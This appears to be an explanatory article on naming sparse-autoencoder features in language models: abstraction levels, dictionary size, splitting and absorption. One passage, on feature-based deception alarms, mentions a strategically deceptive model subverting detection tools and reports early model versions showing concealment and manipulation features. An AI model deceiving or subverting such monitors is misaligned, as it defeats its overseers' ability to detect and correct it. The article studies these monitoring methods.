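# Choosing the Level of Abstraction When Naming Features Inside a Neural Network

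## Features, names and the three levels

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behavior by examining the numbers inside it. They break the network's internal activity into thousands or millions of units, called features, and give each one a short description, called a name, label or explanation. Several names often fit the same feature. If a feature fires when a language model writes "Wait, that can't be right", a researcher might name it after the word "wait", after the grammatical pattern (an interjection that opens a sentence) or after the idea of reconsidering a plan. The last name implies much more about the model than the first.

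### Tokens, activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, the model may receive "Pattern" as "P" followed by "attern". For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called the activation vector. In the earliest layers, this vector mostly reflects the token itself. Later layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so halfway through the network the vector for the word "wait" may also reflect the topic, the language and whether the writer has just noticed a mistake. This mixing causes much of the difficulty in naming features, because a feature that fires at one word may depend on something several sentences earlier.

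The individual numbers in an activation vector make poor units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Each feature gets its own direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the vector, and the directions overlap because there are too many to keep separate. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once.

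"Feature" has two senses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses it for interpretable properties of the input that the model computes, such as "is written in French" and "mentions a dog", two examples from Shi and colleagues. Many authors also use it for the directions that a learning algorithm finds, whether or not those match any such property. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the learned directions "latents" to distinguish the two. The second sense matters here because researchers attach names to the learned directions. A name can easily hide the question of whether a direction matches a property that the model really computes.

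### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on a large collection of activation vectors from the model under study. Its first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is present:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector at one token, $e_i$ is a list of weights for feature $i$, and $b_i$ is an offset. The function ReLU turns negative results into zero. A feature fires on a token when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The second half, the decoder, then tries to rebuild the original vector from these strengths:

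$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $c$ is a constant vector. The $m$ features together form the dictionary, and $m$ is usually much larger than the length of the activation vector. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on activations of 4,096 numbers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

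Training adjusts all of these weights to make a loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the loss is

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to match, which would leave the reconstruction and the set of active features unchanged.

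A small example shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length one: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and the diagonal $(0.71, 0.71)$. The activation $(1, 1)$ is then either the sum of the first two directions, each at strength 1, or the diagonal alone at strength 1.41. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first solution and only $1.41\lambda$ for the second. With many more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many exact solutions, and the penalty pushes training toward those with few active features.

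Newer designs control sparsity more directly. McDougall and colleagues describe one type of SAE that keeps only the $K$ strongest features on each input. Most of the SAEs they trained are of another type, which penalizes the number of active features instead of their total strength. Their dictionaries have about 16,000 to a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active at a time. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries averaged fewer than 300 active features per token.

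Neither term of the loss refers to words, grammar or meaning. A direction for commas and a direction for grief are equally good if they lower the loss by the same amount. The finished dictionary is therefore a numbered list. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, for example, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is number 31,164,353. A person or another language model has to name each entry afterward, usually by reading texts on which the feature fires.

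### Lexical, syntactic and conceptual names

A lexical name refers to particular words, tokens or strings. A syntactic name refers to word form, grammatical role or position in a construction. A conceptual name refers to a meaning that can be expressed in many different words. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), gives an example of each: words starting with "anti-", direct objects, and names of capital cities.

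The three levels differ in how a text can change while the name still applies. "The word 'bank'" applies in a sentence about a river and in one about a mortgage, but not once "bank" is replaced with "lender". "Direct object" applies to "bread" in "she ate bread" and to "Tuesday" in "she dreaded Tuesday", which are unrelated in meaning but have the same grammatical role. A conceptual name such as "borrowing money" should still apply when the text is paraphrased or translated, as long as the meaning stays the same.

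The syntactic level includes several kinds of structure. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) studies word classes such as noun and verb, which it describes as only one level of linguistic abstraction, and lists finer word forms and the dependency relations between words as structure still to examine. Some names combine levels. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features in one dictionary that fire mainly on "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. The name "'the' in mathematical text" has a lexical part and a conceptual part, and either could be wrong on its own. In other cases the combination is expected, because a multilingual model would benefit from treating the German article "die" differently from the English verb.

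The literature often uses "concept" for features at all three levels. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) lists specific tokens, grammatical structures and semantic patterns as kinds of interpretable concept, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature to a general audience as a detector for "a specific concept". A reader who takes the word in its everyday sense will assume that a feature is at the conceptual level before anyone has checked whether it is.

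Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, have a good example of how many readings one token can bear. In the syllogism "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal", a model's response to the token "Socrates" could be a response to

- the word itself, or merely its capital letter (lexical);
- the subject of a premise, or the first position in the sentence (syntactic);
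- a named entity, meaning a particular person, place or organization (conceptual);
- a logical variable, the individual about whom the argument reasons, or the whole pattern of syllogistic reasoning (conceptual).

Zhang and Wang use the example to argue that tokens are bad units for explaining a model, and that learned features might do better. But a researcher who knows only that a feature fires on "Socrates" in this sentence faces the same list. Testing the feature on other sentences would narrow the list. "They put Socrates on trial" keeps the word and the person but makes him the object of the verb. "Fido is a dog; all dogs bark; therefore Fido barks" keeps the grammar and the logical role but removes the philosopher.

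### Level and breadth

Breadth is the number of inputs that fit a name. It varies separately from level, as these examples show:

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Lexical** | the "19" in "COVID-19" | any comma |
| **Conceptual** | the Golden Gate Bridge | transit infrastructure |

Lexical names vary in breadth. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", which is about as narrow as a name can get, while "any comma" is just as lexical and fits most pages of English. Syntactic names also vary, from "the direct object of 'give'" to "any noun". The two conceptual examples come from Templeton and colleagues, whose transit feature fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. "The Golden Gate Bridge" is conceptual too, even though English writers nearly always use the same three words for it. Anthropic reports that the feature also fires on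 discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and Templeton and colleagues found that it fires on relevant images, which no English string could account for.

Names can be ordered by breadth. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines one concept as more specific than another if everything that falls under it also falls under the other. "The Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore more specific than "bridges", which is more specific than "transit infrastructure". This definition does not order names at different levels, because the sets of things they cover usually overlap without either containing the other. For example, "the word 'bridge'" covers "bridge the gap" and a card game, which have nothing to do with structures over water, and the concept of a bridge covers "the span across the bay", which lacks the word, so neither name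 can be widened or narrowed into the other.

Much writing on the subject nevertheless conflates abstraction with breadth. Feldhus and Kopf place their three examples on a single "spectrum of abstraction", from "low-level" lexical features to "high-level" semantic categories. Yet "names of capital cities", at the high end, covers a couple of hundred places, while direct objects, nearer the low end, appear in a large share of sentences. Zhang and Wang describe the readings of "Socrates" as spanning levels of abstraction, but their "granularity problem", whether a dictionary has the right number of features for the concepts in a layer, is mainly about breadth. So is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones.

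The distinction matters because the two mistakes need different fixes. If a feature named "transport" never fires on ferries or trains, naming it after a narrower concept such as "road traffic" may be enough. If it fires on "a vehicle for tax avoidance", the name is probably at the wrong level, and choosing a narrower kind of transport won't fix it.

People can agree on a feature's level of abstraction and still disagree about its breadth. Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on their work, objects that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because most of the texts that activate this feature have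 nothing to do with the bridge.

### When several names fit the same examples

Suppose every text on which a feature fires contains "wait" and is about reconsidering a plan. The lexical and conceptual names then fit equally well, as does the combination, "'wait' when the writer is reconsidering a plan". The syntactic name may fit too if the word always opens its sentence. Reading the same examples more carefully won't show which name is right, because that takes texts that fit one name and not the other, and the sample has none.

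Wang and colleagues give two texts that distinguish a feature for the concept of changing plans from a feature for the word "wait". "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses a change of plan without using the word, so only the concept feature should fire on it. Only the word feature should fire on "Please wait by the entrance", which involves no change of plan.

These cases can go unnoticed for a long time in ordinary text. Suppose a feature tracks reconsidering, and 95 percent of the passages that activate it contain "wait". Someone who reads twenty of those passages, chosen at random, has about a 36 percent chance of finding the word in all twenty ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), and would then have no reason to doubt the lexical name. A hundred passages would almost certainly include an exception, but if the share were 99.9 percent, even a hundred would contain no exception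 about nine times in ten. Choosing a special corpus can make the problem worse. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that step-by-step answers differ from direct answers in their wording as well as their reasoning, so a feature that separates the two could be tracking either.

Observing a feature's effect on the model's output leaves a similar gap. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) write in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* that if strengthening a feature makes a model backtrack, the feature may represent uncertainty or simply make the token "Wait" more likely.

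A feature's name matters once someone relies on it. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a particular feature among the uses of a good dictionary, and a developer might well build an alarm on a feature named "deception". If the feature really tracks words such as "lie" and "betray", the alarm will go off when the model summarizes a spy novel and miss a lie told without such words, as most lies are. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), most of the features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not fire on most of the examples of models lying. Even a feature that does represent the concept of deception may not show that the model is lying, since Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is different from telling them. Developers already draw conclusions from such names. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) describes episodes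 in which features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and takes this as a sign that early versions of the model were aware that their actions were deceptive. That inference assumes the features track the concepts and not just words for them. The model's written reasoning was ambiguous, which makes it less likely that the features were responding to explicit words for deceit, but the activations alone don't rule that out.

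A feature's breadth also affects how useful it is as a deception alarm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) focuses on strategic deception, partly because a model engaged in it might try to subvert the tools developers use against other deceptive behavior. A feature that fired on every poker bluff would deserve the name "deception", but its many alarms could make it hard to find the cases that worry developers most.

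## Choosing the size of the dictionary

Before training a dictionary, researchers choose how many features it will have and how sparse it will be, meaning how few features may be active at once. These choices partly determine whether the dictionary has a single feature for deception or separate ones for poker bluffs, tax fraud and strategic lying. Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features, which need narrower names. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether any size is the right one.

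### Colors, shapes and the sparsity penalty

Leask and colleagues use a toy example in which a network represents colored shapes, with three colors (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary of six features can have one for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square activates "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only "blue square".

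Both dictionaries can rebuild every activation perfectly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions, the penalty is $1.41\lambda$ for one combined feature and $2\lambda$ for two separate ones, as in the earlier example with a diagonal. The difference is larger if the penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths, because the combined dictionary uses one feature where the other uses two. Training therefore pushes a dictionary toward combined features once it is large enough to hold them, even though "blue square" adds no information to "blue" and "square". This is called composition, and it requires many more features. Ten colors and ten shapes need 20 separate features but 100 combined ones.

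The combined features in the dictionary of nine need different names. "Blue" is too broad for the "blue square" feature, which doesn't fire on blue circles or blue triangles. If all shapes are equally common, it fires on only a third of blue things. Someone who reads only the texts on which the feature fires might still accept "blue", because it fits all of them. "Blue" is a good name in the dictionary of six, even though the network is the same.

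### Feature splitting

Researchers saw this dependence on size in some of the earliest dictionaries for language models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data in letters, digits and a few symbols. Leask and colleagues recount that three features replaced it in a larger dictionary: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Broad features for mathematics also split into features for particular kinds of mathematics. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

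A year later, Templeton and colleagues found that a larger dictionary had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. This resembles splitting but affects naming differently. In the base64 case, the small dictionary already covered the texts, only more coarsely, but when a small dictionary lacks a feature for an element, a researcher has no feature to name after that element.

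Splitting a feature can also change its name's level of abstraction. "Algebra" is simply a narrower concept than "mathematics", but "digits in base64" adds a lexical condition ("digits") to a kind of text ("base64").

Some splits cause little trouble. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found two features for words starting with L in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One fires on lowercase "l" and the other on uppercase "L". Both have obvious names, and a user who wants all such words can combine them. To detect splits like this, the researchers train a simple classifier on the best single feature and then add a second. If its F1 score rises by more than 0.03, they count the two features as a split. (F1 combines the share of L words that the classifier catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and equals 1 when both are perfect.)

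### How a feature comes to miss the word "short"

Feature absorption is harder to spot, because it leaves a feature that looks broad but has gaps. In another Gemma dictionary, with about 16,000 features, Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 seemed to mean "words starting with S". Its F1 score for detecting these words was 0.81. It fires on most of them but not on "short".

The model has no trouble spelling "short", and a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the whole activation vector) finds the initial S there. Feature 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, supplies the missing information. The sparsity penalty explains how this happens:

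1. The model's activation for "short" contains a direction for "starts with S" and another for the word itself. An orderly dictionary would activate one feature for each.
2. Training can lower the penalty by adding the S direction to the direction of the "short" feature. That feature alone can then rebuild the activation.
3. The "starts with S" feature must now stay silent on "short", or the S direction would be there twice. Its encoder learns this exception.

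Absorption gives the same saving as in the blue square example, but it doesn't need a larger dictionary, because there are two features both before and after. It works because "short" always starts with S, so the feature for "short" never has to fire when that letter is absent.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this account on artificial data with four known features. When the four occurred independently, a four-feature dictionary recovered all of them. When one occurred only alongside a second, broader feature, the dictionary absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one and left the other two intact. The researchers also tested feature 1085 in the real model. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature did, but had almost no effect once they had removed the S direction from it.

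Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure used probably understates absorption, since it counts only cases in which the letter's own features do not activate at all and a single other feature dominates. The measure also fails in the model's later layers, where the letter information has already moved to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, therefore measures how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction, which works in any layer.

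Absorption makes the names of two features inaccurate. "Words starting with S" is wrong for feature 6510 because the feature doesn't fire on "short", but you can't find this error by looking only at the words on which it fires, since they all start with S. "Words starting with S, except 'short'" is only slightly better, because the full list of exceptions depends on which words have their own features in this dictionary. "The word 'short'" correctly describes when feature 1085 fires, but omits that the feature also signals to the rest of the model that the word starts with S.

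*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examines 36 dictionaries for the same model and, for each letter, picks the narrowest feature that fires on at least 70 percent of the tokens starting with it. Only 5 percent of these features match their letter well. Most are too broad: the one for B also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". In one dictionary, the feature chosen for S is closer to "s near the start". It misses 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of them activate a feature for the fragment "st", which also fires on "estanding". Each feature fires on tokens that the other misses, so the "st" feature is not a narrower version of the S feature. Nearly all the absorbing features in the study overlap with their letter's feature in this way. Evidently, absorption in real dictionaries doesn't require the strict hierarchy that causes it in the artificial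 data.

First letters are a lexical property, and the danger is less well measured for names that describe concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts. In the 36 Gemma dictionaries, features for days of the week often fall outside the feature for time, which suggests the same problem. A feature named "deception" could likewise miss poker bluffs because bluffs have their own feature.

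### Stitching dictionaries together

Larger dictionaries split and recombine the features of smaller ones, but Leask and colleagues showed that they also add features for things the smaller ones miss. A researcher therefore can't choose the size only by how narrow the names should be. The team trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Then they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching, and measured the reconstruction error.

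If inserting a feature into the smaller dictionary lowers the error, the feature has information that the dictionary lacks, and it is called a novel feature. If the error rises, the dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice. Such a feature is called a reconstruction feature, and it can only replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the method sorts features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counts as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. This threshold predicted features' effect on the error fairly well for GPT-2, but the right value for two Gemma dictionaries was 0.4, so the threshold has to be set separately for each model.

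Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure". The closest features in the smallest dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3, and when it is active, that dictionary's error rises about twice as much as the larger one's. Adding all the novel features to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10 percent. Some reconstruction features resembled several features in the smaller dictionary at once, much as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

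To take such features apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary instead of on the model's activations. It rebuilds each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic parts. These are some of the results:

| Feature | Parts found by the meta-SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
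| Rugby | sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android (the operating system) | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The parts are at different levels. "Albert Einstein," "scientists" and "German" are conceptual names, but "words starting with a capital E" is lexical. A conceptual name can therefore fit the texts on which a feature fires and still leave out spelling information that the feature carries.

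The decompositions are informative but incomplete. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the meta-SAE accounts for only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts listed for "Einstein" do not fully make up that feature.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is likely to give a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing a size to suit the task. Their tests give little guidance on which size to choose. As dictionaries grew, single features detected known properties, such as a text's language or a review's sentiment, more accurately on some datasets and less accurately on others. Removing one concept without disturbing others generally got harder, though not with every increase in size.

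### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a right list after all. They assume that a model's representation of a text is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, which they call atoms:

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of atom $i$, $z_i(x)$ is its strength in text $x$, and at most $K$ strengths are above zero in any text. They prove that if the atoms occur in every combination and at varied strengths, no dictionary can describe the representations exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer features in total would sometimes need at least $2K$ of them active.

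This proof doesn't apply to the colored shapes because they don't meet its conditions. Nothing in that example is both red and blue, and every color has the same strength. If colors could be pale or vivid, the single direction for "blue square" would fit only one ratio of blueness to squareness, so the combined features would no longer be perfect substitutes.

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than the full set of atoms. The authors' "recovery principle" says which atoms a small one should find. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms rarer than the $m$ most common ones. A well-trained dictionary of $m$ features recovers atom $i$ whenever

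$$p_i \geq C \cdot T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so larger dictionaries recover rarer atoms and keep the common ones. The guarantee is rather weak. If the share of texts falls with the square of an atom's rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms it is certain to recover. Simulated dictionaries recovered many more.

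Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They trained the dictionaries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search.

Common features should persist as dictionaries grow. In the dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73 percent of one model's features and 69 percent of the other's matched a feature in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. These shares fell to 49 and 39 percent for dictionaries of 32,768 features, which contain more rare features. Two dictionaries of 4,096 features that differed only in their random starting values shared 87 percent of their features.

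**Dictionaries trained on different data should share features.** Between 26 and 59 percent of dictionary directions matched across five mixtures of training texts. With principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data, at most 15 percent matched, and usually close to zero.

**Large dictionaries should contain broad features as well as their narrower versions.** Researchers looked for features that matched first letters and two-letter prefixes, continents and countries, and the ranks of biological classification. On average, matches at every level were best in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features.

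Some broad features vanished at middling sizes and came back later. The table gives the share of words with each prefix on which the best "starts with a" feature fires:

| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, "words starting with a" is a poor name for the broad feature, because separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire on most of the words with those prefixes instead. The largest dictionary has both the narrow features and a broad one that fires on nearly all words starting with "a".

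Peng and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of features a dictionary has available for a family of related atoms, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one feature available, it learns a general pet feature. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn a separate feature for each atom.

The number of active features mattered at least as much as the number available. The researchers had allowed 32 active features in the small dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in every dictionary, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from overly strict sparsity, which would mean that sparsity caused much of what earlier work attributed to size. But allowing 128 active features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries also lowered persistence, to 59 and 64 percent.

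The middle row of the table also shows why a feature's name may not carry over to another dictionary even when its direction does. The 2,048-feature version of "starts with a" points in almost the same direction as the version in the largest dictionary, easily close enough to count as a match, yet it doesn't fire on most words starting with "ab". When Peng and colleagues matched features by when they fired instead of by direction, persistence in the 4,096-feature dictionaries was 60 and 66 percent. These figures are the better ones for anyone hoping to reuse names, because a name depends on when a feature fires.

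The size of a dictionary can affect the level of a feature's name as well as its breadth. One feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary fires on the word "transform", but also on Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* and a question about Autobots, the robots of the *Transformers* films, neither of which contains the word. No name at a single level fits all of these. In the largest dictionary, separate features cover the word, the film franchise, the electrical device, sequences of geometric transformations and the idea of change. Someone who failed to name the small dictionary's feature might conclude that the model doesn't separate words from concepts, when in fact the dictionary had too few features to separate them.

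### Where the two accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from counting different things. Peng and colleagues count how many of a small dictionary's features reappear in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues look for features in the larger dictionaries that the small one lacks. Even if all 4,096 features of a small dictionary reappeared in one of 131,072, about 97 percent of the larger dictionary would still have no counterpart. Both groups agree that small dictionaries miss some features and that some features are mixtures.

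The two groups disagree about which features are mixtures. Leask and colleagues break the features of a large dictionary into parts that resemble the features of a smaller one. Peng and colleagues treat the features of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms and describe smaller dictionaries' features as mixtures of them. A larger dictionary will keep producing new combinations if Leask and colleagues are right, but should approach a stable list of features if Peng and colleagues are right and its sparsity is set correctly.

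Sparsity may also explain some of this disagreement. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries averaged 35 to 44 active features, and that number hardly rose as the dictionaries grew 128-fold. Under the atomic theory, mixtures should appear in a large dictionary with so few active features. Training the same GPT-2 dictionaries with more active features would test this, as would applying a meta-SAE to Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary. So far, the favorable results come only from embedding models. Peng and colleagues list as a next step tests on the internal activations of other language models, where most feature naming takes place.

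The form of the sparsity constraint also matters. Peng and colleagues' dictionaries keep a fixed number of the strongest features and add no further penalty, so using one feature where two are allowed brings no direct benefit. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the older kind of objective, which penalizes the total strength of the active features. Under that objective, an optimal dictionary never has a feature that fires only while another is active. For example, a "labrador" feature that fires only alongside "dog" can't be optimal, because training can always lower the penalty by adding the dog direction to "labrador" and turning "dog" off on labradors.

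Dorrell also shows that this objective favors splitting features until, given enough of them, the best solution has one for each distinct direction in the data, except for activations too close to the average to be worth encoding. This is because when two features are active on a text, a new feature pointing straight at that text's activation can represent it equally well with a lower penalty. Names in such a dictionary would describe individual texts or small clusters. The mathematics assumes perfect optimization, which real training doesn't achieve, but a public GPT-2 dictionary fits it well. On the kind of text used for training, Dorrell found no violations of the mathematical conditions among about 14 million pairs of features.

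The same model could seem to have a general concept of dogs under one objective and only concepts of separate breeds under another. A missing broad feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the broad concept.

### Description length as a guide to size

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing a dictionary by its description length, the number of bits it takes to tell someone which features are active and how strongly. The idea is older than sparse autoencoders for language models. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) used it to choose the size and sparsity of dictionaries for tasks such as removing noise from data. For a dictionary of $m$ features with $K$ active at a time, an upper bound on the length is roughly

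$$K\,(B + \log_2 m),$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for each feature's strength and $\log_2 m$ is the number needed to say which feature it is. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features for the same accuracy, but each one costs more bits to identify, so the best size lies somewhere in between.

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 raw activation numbers would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens would need only one active feature, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits instead, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets rather than adding them. At about 2,000 bits, the ordinary dictionary still has the shortest description, but by a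 much smaller margin. The comparison also favors the ordinary dictionary because its description is inexact, while the two alternatives lose nothing.

The comparison is fair only between dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. By the same formula, Leask and colleagues' smallest dictionary needs about 580 bits per token and their largest needs about 1,030, but the largest has less than half the error.

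Ayonrinde and colleagues compared dictionaries with the same error in an experiment on images of handwritten digits. Small dictionaries with many active features learned dots and fragments, while very large ones with few active features learned nearly whole digits, much like memorized examples. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features were pen strokes that could appear in several digits. Strokes are also the easiest features to name usefully, since "a slanted line at the top" describes part of many images.

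Description length can also indicate when a combined feature is worth having. Suppose properties A and B each occur in 10 percent of texts. A dictionary can have a feature for each, or it can have three that never fire together: "A only", "B only" and "both". Sparsity alone always favors the three. If A and B are independent, two features need about 0.94 bits per text and three need 0.95, so the combined feature isn't worth having. If half of the texts with A also have B, the three features need only 0.86 bits. People name things in a similar way, using set phrases such as "fish and chips" for things that often occur together.

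However, the criterion doesn't prevent all needless combinations. For the three colors and three shapes, the same calculation gives 5.5 bits for the six separate features and 4.5 for the nine combined ones. These figures leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. The nine-feature dictionary would need more of them, but this difference matters less as the dataset grows.

Arranging broad and narrow concepts in a hierarchy reduces description length. Recording whether a text is about an animal, and then whether the animal is a bird only if there is one, takes fewer bits than treating "bird" and "other animal" as unrelated features. This is one motivation for the nested and hierarchical designs, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), that the next section covers.

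There is little later evidence for description length, and most of it comes from images. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) introduces a penalty that concentrates activity on fewer dictionary entries. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, this penalty gave lower reconstruction error than the usual sparsity penalty while using fewer entries, which the paper interprets as a shorter total description. The paper did not test whether the entries were easier for people to name.

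Other results suggest that sparsity deserves as much attention as size. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* measures how many features have to be active together to pick out a class of photographs or a star rating in restaurant and business reviews. In dictionaries that keep only the strongest features, this number depended heavily on how many features were active and hardly at all on the dictionary's size. Size can still matter, however. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on models that play board games, in which dictionaries of 8,192 features captured known facts about the board better than dictionaries of 4,096. The two sizes were indistinguishable on standard scores that don't use such facts.

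### Checking a name against parents and siblings

There is no accepted way to find the right size, so a researcher should check each feature's name against the other features in the same dictionary. The most useful comparisons are with the feature's parents, broader features that fire on most of the same texts, and its siblings, which divide a parent's texts among them.

Parents are fairly easy to find by counting the texts on which features fire. Peng and colleagues treat one feature as the parent of a narrower one if it fires on at least 70 percent of the narrower feature's texts, with an allowance for chance, and the narrower feature fires on no more than half of the parent's texts. The parent must also fire at least five times as often on the narrower feature's texts as on texts in general. They found 114,762 such pairs in one of their largest dictionaries, some of which form chains such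 as "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns". Some parents are too broad to be informative. In the Gemma dictionaries, most features had a parent that fired on more than 1 percent of all tokens. When the parent was more specific than that, it was a true general term for the narrower feature about 70 percent of the time, as "news media" is for "Reuters".

Siblings and absorbing features fire on texts that fit the draft name but do not activate the feature. If the same few features keep firing on those texts, the name probably describes the whole family and should be narrower. If many different features each account for a word or two, as with "short", the name may be the best one available, but it needs a warning that the feature will miss cases and should not be used alone as a detector. These checks should use the kind of text the name will be applied to. Dorrell found that a GPT-2 feature for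 French loan words had no strict subordinates in the mostly English training text but became the parent of a grammatical feature on French Wikipedia.

A family can also mix levels of abstraction. In Peng and colleagues' dictionary, the "nutritional information" feature has a child whose published examples are all copies of one sentence from food labels, about daily values and a 2,000-calorie diet. The parent is named for a concept, but the child may track only that sentence. Another feature in the food family is automatically labeled "mashed potatoes", and all five of its published examples ask how long mashed potatoes keep. If a recipe for mashed potatoes activates the "potatoes" feature but not the "mashed potatoes" feature, the narrower name should mention storage.

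## Training dictionaries to capture meaning rather than wording

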